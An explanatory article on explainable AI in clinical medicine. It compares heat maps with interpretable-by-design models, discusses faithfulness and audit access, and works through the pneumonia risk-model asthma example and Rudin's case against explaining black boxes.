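# Interpretable Models, Heat Maps and the Checking of Explanations in Clinical AI

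## Two kinds of explanation and what it means to check one

Clinical AI is software that computes a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a treatment suggestion from a patient's data. Radiologists already use it to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. Many of these systems are deep neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical settings that no person can make sense of by reading them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people some account of how such a system arrived at its output. It has two main approaches. Developers can run a separate method on the network after training, which yields a post-hoc explanation. Or they can restrict the form of the model so that a person can follow some or all of its computation, which makes the model interpretable by design.

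Physicians disagree about how much explanation they need. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers but explainability as only recommended. The panel reasoned that a reproducible tool with good trial results can merit use without a mechanistic account of every prediction. The reviewers themselves hold that explanations contribute strongly to trust, above all in high-stakes decisions, but are not strictly required everywhere.

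### One X-ray, explained in two ways

*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) uses a cancer patient's chest X-ray from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with their radiology reports. The cancer appears as a hilar mass, a growth where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. A clinician given only the words "lung cancer" for this image can agree or disagree but has no explanation to check.

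The researchers trained an ordinary image classifier, InceptionV3, on the collection and applied three post-hoc methods to it. LIME hides patches of the image at random and records which patches change the output most. SHAP divides the credit for the output among the parts of the image, and Grad-CAM works backwards from the output to one of the network's late layers. Each method produces a heat map, which marks the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the output. A radiologist with over ten years' experience scored the maps from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). LIME and Grad-CAM received 0, and SHAP received 1. The radiologist noted that such maps often marked clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

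The same team also built XpertXAI, a model in which an image network scores 17 findings that a radiologist listed, including "Mass" and "Consolidation". A decision tree (a set of branching yes-or-no rules) then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. For the X-ray with the hilar mass, the model displayed "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum", which is close to what a radiologist would write.

The comparison is too limited to show that the heat maps failed and the findings succeeded. The heat maps describe InceptionV3, while the findings come from a different model, XpertXAI, and a single radiologist scored the explanations on only 60 X-rays. More importantly, the radiologist judged whether each explanation made medical sense. A heat map over healthy lung can look senseless because the method misdescribed the classifier, but it may also be that the classifier really relied on that patch of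 lung. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether the method or the classifier is at fault.

XpertXAI displays the two findings with the highest scores, whether or not the decision tree used them to reach the diagnosis. A follow-up paper, *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), presents an X-ray with a hilar mass for which XpertXAI displayed "Mass" and "Opacities", although the findings drawn from the report were a mass and an irregular hilum. The paper's newer model ranks findings by how much each contributed to the diagnosis, and it displayed the mass and the irregular hilum. Someone who reads "Opacities" on the XpertXAI display learns what the image network detected, but may learn nothing about why the model diagnosed cancer.

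### What happens between the image and the diagnosis

Both models begin with an image network, which is the source of much of the difficulty in explaining them. Developers train the network on thousands of labeled images. It passes an image's pixels through layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each possible label. At first the scores are useless. A training program measures how far they are from the correct labels, slightly adjusts the network's settings (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Most of the layers make up the encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. A much smaller final step computes the diagnosis from that list. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers. One of them might rise with dense tissue at the hilum, with the lettering a hospital prints on its films, or with a mixture of features that has no name.

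Ordinary training rewards correct labels, however the network gets them. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can tell zebras from salmon either by stripes and gills or by savanna and river, with the same answers. The medical equivalent is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) reports that some models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) relied on the chest drains doctors use to treat it.

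The usual measure of accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the 2026 experiment by Rafferty and colleagues, plain InceptionV3 averaged 0.68 over six labels, XpertXAI 0.74 and its successor 0.80. These figures measure how well each model ranks patients, but not which features it uses to rank them. For example, a pneumothorax model that detects drains can score very well until it is tested on patients who have not been treated yet.

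### How clinical researchers classify explanations

Besides the stage at which they arise (post-hoc or by design), explanations can be classified by scope. A local explanation, such as the heat map of the hilar mass, covers one patient's result. A global explanation, such as the full list of points in a risk score, covers the behaviour of the whole model. Some methods, such as SHAP, can provide both. SHAP values explain one patient's result, but a researcher can add them up over a cohort to find out which inputs the model relies on in general. Innani and colleagues also separate model-specific methods, which need access to a network's internals, from model-agnostic ones, which only require submitting inputs and recording outputs. They find that most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

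Explanations also differ in form, which is what the clinician actually sees.

| Form | What the reader receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colours laid over the image | Grad-CAM on a chest X-ray |
| Feature scores | A number for each input | SHAP values for age, blood pressure and laboratory results |
| Surrogate model | A simple model that imitates the complex one | The small local model that LIME fits around one patient's result |
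| Similar cases | Past cases or stored examples that resemble the new one | A known malignant mass next to the patient's |
| Named findings | Scores for clinical terms | "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum" |
| Text | A report or a rationale in sentences | A language model's description of an X-ray |

The form of an explanation does not determine whether the model uses it to reach a diagnosis or a separate method produces it afterwards. *Attri-Net* (2024) presents a chest X-ray model whose explanations are images, much like heat maps, but the model is interpretable by design because it computes its diagnosis from those images. Explanations that name findings can also be post-hoc, as when a method probes a finished network for its sensitivity to a concept such as necrosis.

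The line between post-hoc and by design is less firm than the two labels suggest. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) considers a decision tree so large that nobody can take it in. All its rules are visible, but a separate procedure has to extract the few that matter for a given patient. The paper also describes a linear model, normally the textbook case of transparency, whose inputs are numbers produced by an encoder. No doctor could say what its coefficients refer to, even though anyone can read them. Counterfactuals, which are small changes to the input that would flip the result, also blur the line. A separate program usually finds them after training, but they are true of the model, since anyone who submits the changed input will get the other result.

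*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) falls between the two kinds of explanation. It trains small regressions on two pretrained, frozen CT encoders to estimate eight findings that radiologists use to describe lung nodules. An additive final step then computes the risk of malignancy from the estimated findings and the nodule's size, so a reader can see how much each term contributes. But the encoders remain opaque, and the estimated findings matched the radiologists' ratings only modestly. The models reached an AUROC of 0.86, similar to that of nodule size alone, so the readable findings may have added little to the prediction they appear to explain.

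Because of cases like these, Rizzo and colleagues replace the division with a continuum. That seems reasonable as a description, but the division still helps show what to test. The entire link between a post-hoc explanation and the model is in doubt. If a model is interpretable by design, the open questions are how much of the computation stays hidden in the encoder and whether the display shows the part that produced the diagnosis.

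Papers use "interpretable" and "explainable" inconsistently, which makes all this harder to follow. As a result, a vendor who calls a product explainable has conveyed very little. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two terms interchangeably. Innani and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for what a pathologist can understand directly from a model's structure or native output, and "explainability" for evidence that accompanies the output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* applies "explainable AI" to everything.

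### Faithfulness and plausibility

The main distinction in this field comes from research on language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other, as four simplified cases illustrate.

| | Plausible to a clinician | Implausible to a clinician |
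|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A heat map marks a tumour, and the cancer score drops when someone obscures the tumour. | A heat map marks a hospital's text label, and the model does rely on the label. The map correctly reveals a bad model. |
| Unfaithful | A heat map marks a collapsed lung, but the model relied on the chest drain. | A heat map marks empty space beside the chest, but the model relied on the tumour. |

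There is a real example of the top right cell. *Attri-Net* added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to training X-rays of patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and left the other X-rays without it. The model's global explanation for cardiomegaly then showed the text legibly. A radiologist scoring that picture for clinical relevance would presumably give it a 0, but a hospital would want to see it before buying the model.

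The bottom left cell is the dangerous one, because a clinician cannot tell it apart from the cell above by inspecting the map. A heat map may overlap a lesion merely because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes. Researchers still overlook this. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that heat maps coincided with visible infiltrates in correctly classified cases and treats the match as validation of the model, but the match is evidence only of plausibility. When two methods disagree about the same image, reviewers may also be tempted to keep the map that fits their own reading and discard the other, which would introduce confirmation bias into the audit.

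Models that are interpretable by design also need checking, because Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified. Their example is attention weights, the numbers with which many networks weight the parts of their input. Researchers had taken these as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Innani and colleagues still class attention as intrinsic, which is correct about when the explanation arises but does not show that it is faithful.

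Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so the two will always disagree on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs. This is also more practical for a hospital, since a method might describe a model well on ordinary X-rays and badly on portable ones.

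### Why there is no answer key

A biopsy or a year of follow-up can, at least in principle, settle whether a patient had cancer, but there is no comparable reference for checking the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot supply one by judgement, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A radiologist's outline of the tumour cannot serve as the reference either, because it shows what the model should have used, which may not be what it did use.

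Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe the resulting problem. Suppose a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays and a general hospital does not. A classifier trained on X-rays from both could predict cancer from the timestamp or from the tumours. A heat map should mark the timestamp in the first case but not in the second, and nobody knows in advance which case applies.

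Their solution is to build data in which the answer is known. They keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the images can then be right, on average, at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*) of the time, so at *r* = 0.5 it can do no better than chance. Next they alter the images in one of the new classes, for instance by adding a watermark. Any model that scores far above 50% must be using the alteration, so a faithful heat map should place nearly all its weight on the altered area.

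The team trained 100 such models on photographs of similar-looking birds, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those models, none of the five heat-map methods tested, which included LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, consistently concentrated its weight on the altered area. SHAP did best, with 69% of its weight on the altered area when that area covered 40% of the image. A random map would have put 40% there. The result shows that popular methods can miss what a model depends on, though a test on bird photographs doesn't show that any particular clinical heat map is wrong.

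A chest X-ray benchmark gave similar results for vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) kept only images for which the marked region had a verified causal effect on the prediction. None of 11 existing methods located that region consistently, although the paper's own method did better. Other researchers remove or alter the part of an image that an explanation highlights and measure how the output changes. This test doesn't require knowing the correct region in advance, but it depends on other assumptions.

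Most clinical studies have not checked their explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports that, of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, 179 included some form of explanation and only one formally measured the explanation's quality.

### Three questions and three people who might ask them

Disputes about explanations often confuse three questions: whether the explanation matches the model, whether the model is right about medicine, and whether the explanation helps the person who reads it. Each needs different evidence. Tests on the model itself, such as those with planted watermarks, help check whether the explanation matches it. Checking whether the model is medically right requires results from new patients, preferably at other hospitals. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*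 cites a study in which nearly half of the deep learning models lost at least some performance on such external tests. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to watch clinicians make decisions with and without it.

An explanation that passes one test may fail another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers about a text by highlighting words. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to how the system computed its answers.

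Much of the philosophical debate over post-hoc methods is about how faithful an explanation must be to the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, objects that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that human experts also give reasons that do not reproduce how they reached a judgement, and that we rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. If the finding holds up, it is a good reason to display heat maps in that setting, but it gives no reason to believe what the maps imply about the model. A hospital that wants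 to use the maps to find shortcuts in the model needs them to be accurate.

An explanation is checkable for a given person if they can test it against the model's computation with the access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets a person submit inputs and record outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the activity of some neurons. White-box access lets them inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

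The developer normally has all of these, and so can scramble the weights to see whether a heat map changes, or retrain the model on images without the suspicious hospital label.

An outside auditor, such as a regulator, an academic group or a hospital's own staff, has only the access the developer grants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum, since repeated queries reveal how the system behaves in practice. With black-box access, an auditor can hide part of an image and record the new score, but cannot run Grad-CAM. Auditors do not always get even this. A vendor of radiotherapy software may ask a hospital for its scans and send back the finished results without letting the hospital use the system, according to *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*. *YOLO11m-Based Artificial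 Intelligence Versus Orthopaedic Physician Panels for Arthroscopy-Referenced Three-Category MRI Classification* discloses that the developers of its model, which classifies shoulder injuries, withheld the weights and source code as commercially sensitive and did not make the working software available for independent evaluation. Public documents provide little of the missing information. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared. Reports on 47% of the devices omitted the study design, more than half omitted the size of the training sample, and over 95% omitted the demographic make-up.

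A clinician at the bedside usually has one output for one patient and whatever explanation the vendor chose to display. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists the image areas a model relied on among the things clinicians want vendors to explain, and suggests showing them with a heat map or a similar post-hoc method. The clinician can compare such a map with the patient's anatomy but cannot test it against the model. The physician can still read the X-ray and overrule the software, so *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) goes too far in describing a physician in this position as reduced to uncritical reliance. Named findings allow somewhat more checking. A radiologist can look for the mass and, if the software also displays its rule, confirm that the diagnosis follows from the findings, but cannot check how the encoder got from pixels to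 "Mass". A clinician can redo the whole calculation by hand only when the inputs are ordinary measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and the software displays every term.

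## A pneumonia risk score whose explanation is the model itself

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. But the researchers considered the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

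A rule from another, less accurate model alarmed the researchers. That model learned readable if-then rules, and according to this one, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below the average. But the researchers wanted predictions that doctors could use before deciding whom to admit. Doctors who followed a model with this rule would send asthma patients home, without the care that had kept such patients alive.

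The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have tested this without looking inside a network, by submitting the same patient's record with and without asthma. They also knew of possible fixes, such as retraining without the asthma input. But they worried about patterns nobody had thought to test for. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

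### Adding up one patient's risk

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia, of whom 1,542 died. It has 46 inputs, including age, asthma, blood tests and findings from a chest X-ray. On these they trained an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate terms:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

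Here *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death. The link function *g* converts that probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that contributions can be added without the probability leaving the range from 0 to 1. The intercept β₀ is every patient's starting score. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one input, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid that gives them for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

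The training program builds the one-input curves from many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of inputs whose joint effect explains some of the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the model to 56 terms, including the 46 one-input curves.

This example uses an invented 86-year-old patient with asthma, low diastolic blood pressure and fast breathing. The points for age come from the published curve, and the intercept corresponds to a death rate of about 10%. The other numbers are made up.

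| Term | Points (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Low diastolic blood pressure | +0.60 |
| Fast breathing | +0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate as a pair | +0.05 |
| Asthma | −0.20 |
| The other 51 terms together | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **−1.10** |

The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^1.10), or about 25%. A doctor can see that asthma lowered the score and, if they disagree, change the term. Deleting the term raises the total to −0.90 and the risk to 29%. Redrawing the term so that asthma adds 0.20 gives a risk of 33%. Deletion does not shift the average score, because the training program centres every term to average zero across the training patients.

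However, the data don't show what the asthma term should be. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) uses what appears to be the same dataset and describes it as records of inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. If the datasets are the same, the data include no asthma patients who stayed at home. A doctor who redraws the term probably improves it, but replaces an estimate with a medical judgement that isn't based on data.

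The other curves revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Lengerich and colleagues reported that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

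The heart-rate curve revealed a defect in the records. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had evidently entered normal rates as 0. A hospital that entered a normal heart rate of 80 into the model would be using a part of the curve where the data contained no patients.

None of this visibly reduced accuracy. Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUROC for both problems.

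| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison omits the 1990s neural network. That network had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02 in AUROC, which would make it about as accurate as the additive model, and the later conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes the two as equally accurate. Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used bands defined by medical experts, such as ages 64 to 68. When the team gave the additive model those bands instead of exact values,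 its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

The readmission model is harder to read. It has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so the paper displays only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. The displayed numbers are exactly those the model used, which no heat map can guarantee. But readers see only a small part of the model, much as they would with the decision tree Sokol and Vogt describe, which is too large to take in.

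### What SHAP values leave open

The usual alternative is to train a black box and apply SHAP to it afterwards. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting central lymph node metastasis* (2026), a study of thyroid cancer, does this with boosted trees and presents the resulting plots as an answer to the "black-box" limitation. SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the patient's output and a baseline output:

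$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. The difference in square brackets is the change in output when input *i* joins the group. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every order in which the inputs could join.

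The result resembles the score sheet of an additive model, with one number per input and a meaningful total. The resemblance is misleading. Suppose that A and B are two drugs, each coded 1 if the patient takes it and 0 if not, and that two models predict the risk of a bleed:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.2AB

*g* = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.1B

According to *f*, the drugs are dangerous only in combination. According to *g*, each adds some risk independently.

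| Patient | Risk under *f* | Risk under *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug (the baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A alone | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both drugs | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For the patient who takes both drugs, *f* and *g* give the same SHAP values, 0.1 for each drug. Under *f*, adding A first changes nothing, while adding it after B raises the risk by 0.2, so A's average is 0.1. Under *g*, adding A raises the risk by 0.1 in either order, so its average is also 0.1. The same holds for B. A doctor thinking of stopping B still needs to know which model is in use, because stopping it would cut the predicted risk to 0.1 under *f* but only to 0.2 under *g*.

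The SHAP values are correct by their own definition, but they hold too little information to identify the model. Anyone who can query the model could find out which formula it uses by submitting a patient who takes A alone, but a doctor who has only the display cannot do this. An additive model that allows pairwise terms could represent either formula, and a reader with all its terms could add them up to get the prediction for A alone.

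### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should stop relying on such explanations. She uses "explanation" in the sense common in this field, to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what a black box does. A perfect replica would make the original unnecessary, so an explanation of a true black box has to be wrong for some inputs. If it is right for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether the next patient is in the other 10%, and so cannot trust the explanation or, Rudin concludes, the black box.

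Matching outputs would still not be enough, because a replica can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS may have used only those.

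Finally, the owner of a black box with an explanation attached has two models to troubleshoot. Rudin sees no reason to take on that extra work if an interpretable model is just as accurate. She suggests a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

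The point about replicas works well against LIME, which fits a small imitation model, but less well against SHAP. A statement can be true of a model without reproducing it. The two values of 0.1 in the drug example are true of both *f* and *g*, but they are incomplete. Rudin also objects to incompleteness, and suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That seems the better objection, and it doesn't depend on the claim that every explanation must be false somewhere.

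Distrusting an explanation does not justify distrusting the black box, because a hospital may have other grounds for trusting the model, such as good results in trials. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his case before replying to it. London holds that evidence that a treatment works matters more to patients than an account of why. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy.

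The pneumonia case poses a problem for London's argument. Accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, and a model that rated them low-risk would have scored better. A randomised trial could have revealed it, but only by letting the model send some asthma patients home. Reading one of the model's curves revealed it without endangering anyone.

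Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, adds that trial results carry over less reliably for models than for drugs, because a model can perform worse even at another hospital in the same city. He cites a system for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue instead that accuracy benefits patients only if doctors respond sensibly to the output, and that people with expertise in a field tend to reject algorithms they find opaque. A readable model that is somewhat less accurate could therefore do more good. This is a prediction about how doctors behave, and the paper makes it only for some cases. A trial that measured patients' health, as London proposes, would also show which of the two systems helped more.

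### Where accuracy is lost

Rudin's proposed rule matters only if accurate interpretable models exist. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict, which is weaker than saying they never do. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of laboratory results. With such data, she finds little difference between methods once the data are well prepared. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

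Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. For a finite dataset, many models are often almost equally accurate but predict differently for individual cases. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes functions that a simple model can approximate, so one of its members is likely to be interpretable. She suspects this happens often, but her argument gives no way to tell in advance whether it does for a given dataset.

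The largest recent clinical test of such models supports her view for structured data. Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 387,407 emergency visits to one US hospital to predict which patients doctors would admit. Their main model was an explainable boosting machine, a widely used program for fitting additive models of the kind Caruana and colleagues built. They trained it on patients from earlier years and tested it on 77,481 later visits. Two hours after arrival, its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.821 for a black box of boosted trees and 0.742 for logistic regression. Requiring separate, readable terms lowered the AUROC by only 0.004, but also requiring those terms to be straight lines lowered it by 0.079. The 0.004 gap was statistically significant because there were so many test visits,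 but few hospitals would notice it.

After training, the team recalibrated the model's probabilities with another curve to match observed admission rates more closely. A doctor who adds up the terms cannot get the final probability unless the software also shows that curve, which weakens the claim that a reader can follow the whole computation.

Accuracy may depend more on the choice of inputs than on the form of the model. Şakiroğlu and Çolak left out laboratory results and free text. They cite a 2023 study by Kishore and colleagues that included keywords from clinical notes, social and economic data and pathology results, and reached an AUROC of at least 0.93 with boosted trees. The two studies also had different patients, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.93 doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. An additive model could use the same keywords, but with thousands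 of them it would become as unwieldy as the readmission model.

The belief in a general trade-off between accuracy and explainability is still common. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026), a study from Ontario, describes explainable boosting machines as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability". On the pneumonia and emergency data, the loss of accuracy was tiny or zero.

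A curve for each pixel would not explain an image model, because a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that interpretability needs a different definition for images. Grote distinguishes strong interpretability by design, meaning simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate kind that combines deep learning with more readable parts. He thinks simple models are unlikely to replace deep learning where it performs exceptionally well. Bektaş and Gönen (2025) defend Rudin's position for medicine in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, but they also concede that scores simple enough to compute by hand may lack accuracy on complex data.

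Grote has more hope for the moderate kind. One example is BagNets, image networks that score small patches separately and combine the scores linearly. They came close to the best networks on a standard test of everyday photographs. Another is the prototype network, which compares parts of an image with stored examples. But a reader still cannot see how a BagNet scored a patch, so even if it matched the best networks' accuracy, it would be less readable than the pneumonia model. Grote also stresses that the question is empirical and that a new architecture could reopen the gap at any time. If it did, he would still lean towards the model whose behaviour is stable and reasonably well understood, which he acknowledges is a value judgement.

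### What the curves cannot settle

Some clinical teams now choose additive models for Rudin's reasons. *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (2026) uses an explainable boosting machine in perinatal mental health care for Aboriginal women, partly because post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful. Anything the software displays is then faithful to the model, but the team still cannot tell from a curve alone whether it reflects the disease, the treatment or an accident of the data.

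The asthma curve accurately shows how the model scores risk, but it is misleading about asthma itself. Doctors could explain it only because they knew about intensive care, which the curve does not show. Lengerich and colleagues try to make use of this weakness by looking for places where a risk curve jumps, or falls where biology suggests it should rise, and treating these as possible signs that treatment affected the outcomes.

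In recent intensive-care records, for example, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and dropped when creatinine was extremely high. The same records show that doctors used continuous dialysis much more often once creatinine reached 3 mg/dL, and again once it reached 6 mg/dL. This suggests that dialysis saved the sickest patients and that some with lower creatinine might benefit from it. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that proving this would take prospective studies, and that some of the jumps may only reflect sparse data.

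SHAP has the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (2026), a review of models for a severe gallbladder infection, discusses a study in which SHAP ranked low potassium or sodium as an important predictor. The review warns against calling this a newly discovered risk factor, because the low levels may reflect how ill the patients already were, how doctors had treated them or when the samples were taken.

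In the emergency study, the problem extends to the outcome. The model predicts whether doctors admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission. It can therefore reproduce the hospital's habits accurately, including the bad ones, and display them in clear curves.

Correlated inputs make individual curves hard to read, even as descriptions of the model. Şakiroğlu and Çolak entered arrival on foot and arrival by ambulance as separate inputs, which ranked first and second in importance. The two inputs largely record the same fact, and the authors recommend merging them in future models. Another of their curves lowers the predicted likelihood of admission as patients receive more *different* drugs in the emergency department. But each extra drug also raises the total number of doses, which pushes the prediction up. Only the sum of both terms shows how one more drug changes the prediction.

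The same difficulty affects editing the model. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing a correlated input changes the remaining curves. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs to the pneumonia model, so if a team removed asthma and retrained, some of the misleading benefit could move to those terms. Setting the asthma term to zero without retraining avoids that shift, but any part of the effect already in the other terms remains.

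Correlation also allows equally accurate additive models to have different curves. Suppose two blood tests always rose together in the training data, and together should add 0.4 points to the score. One model might give all 0.4 to the first test, while another gives 0.2 to each. Both models give the same score to every patient in the data, but different scores to a new patient in whom only the first test is raised. Here two models, each with its own correct explanation, fit the same data, whereas the trouble with SHAP was that one explanation fitted two models.

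Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data or the algorithm may produce a completely different model of similar accuracy. She regards this partly as an advantage, since experts can pick the version they find easiest to interpret. But a doctor who picks the curve that looks most sensible will tend to find that the model agrees with medical opinion, and may then mistake that agreement for evidence.

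Caruana and colleagues give a milder example from real data. When they fitted the pneumonia model with splines, which are smooth curves, the predicted risk rose gently with age. The version built from trees had small jumps at 67 and 86. The tree version was more accurate overall, so they think its extra detail is probably genuine, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether any particular jump is real. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and changes in insurance. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an artefact. They attribute an apparent drop in risk after 100 to overfitting, because so few patients were that old.

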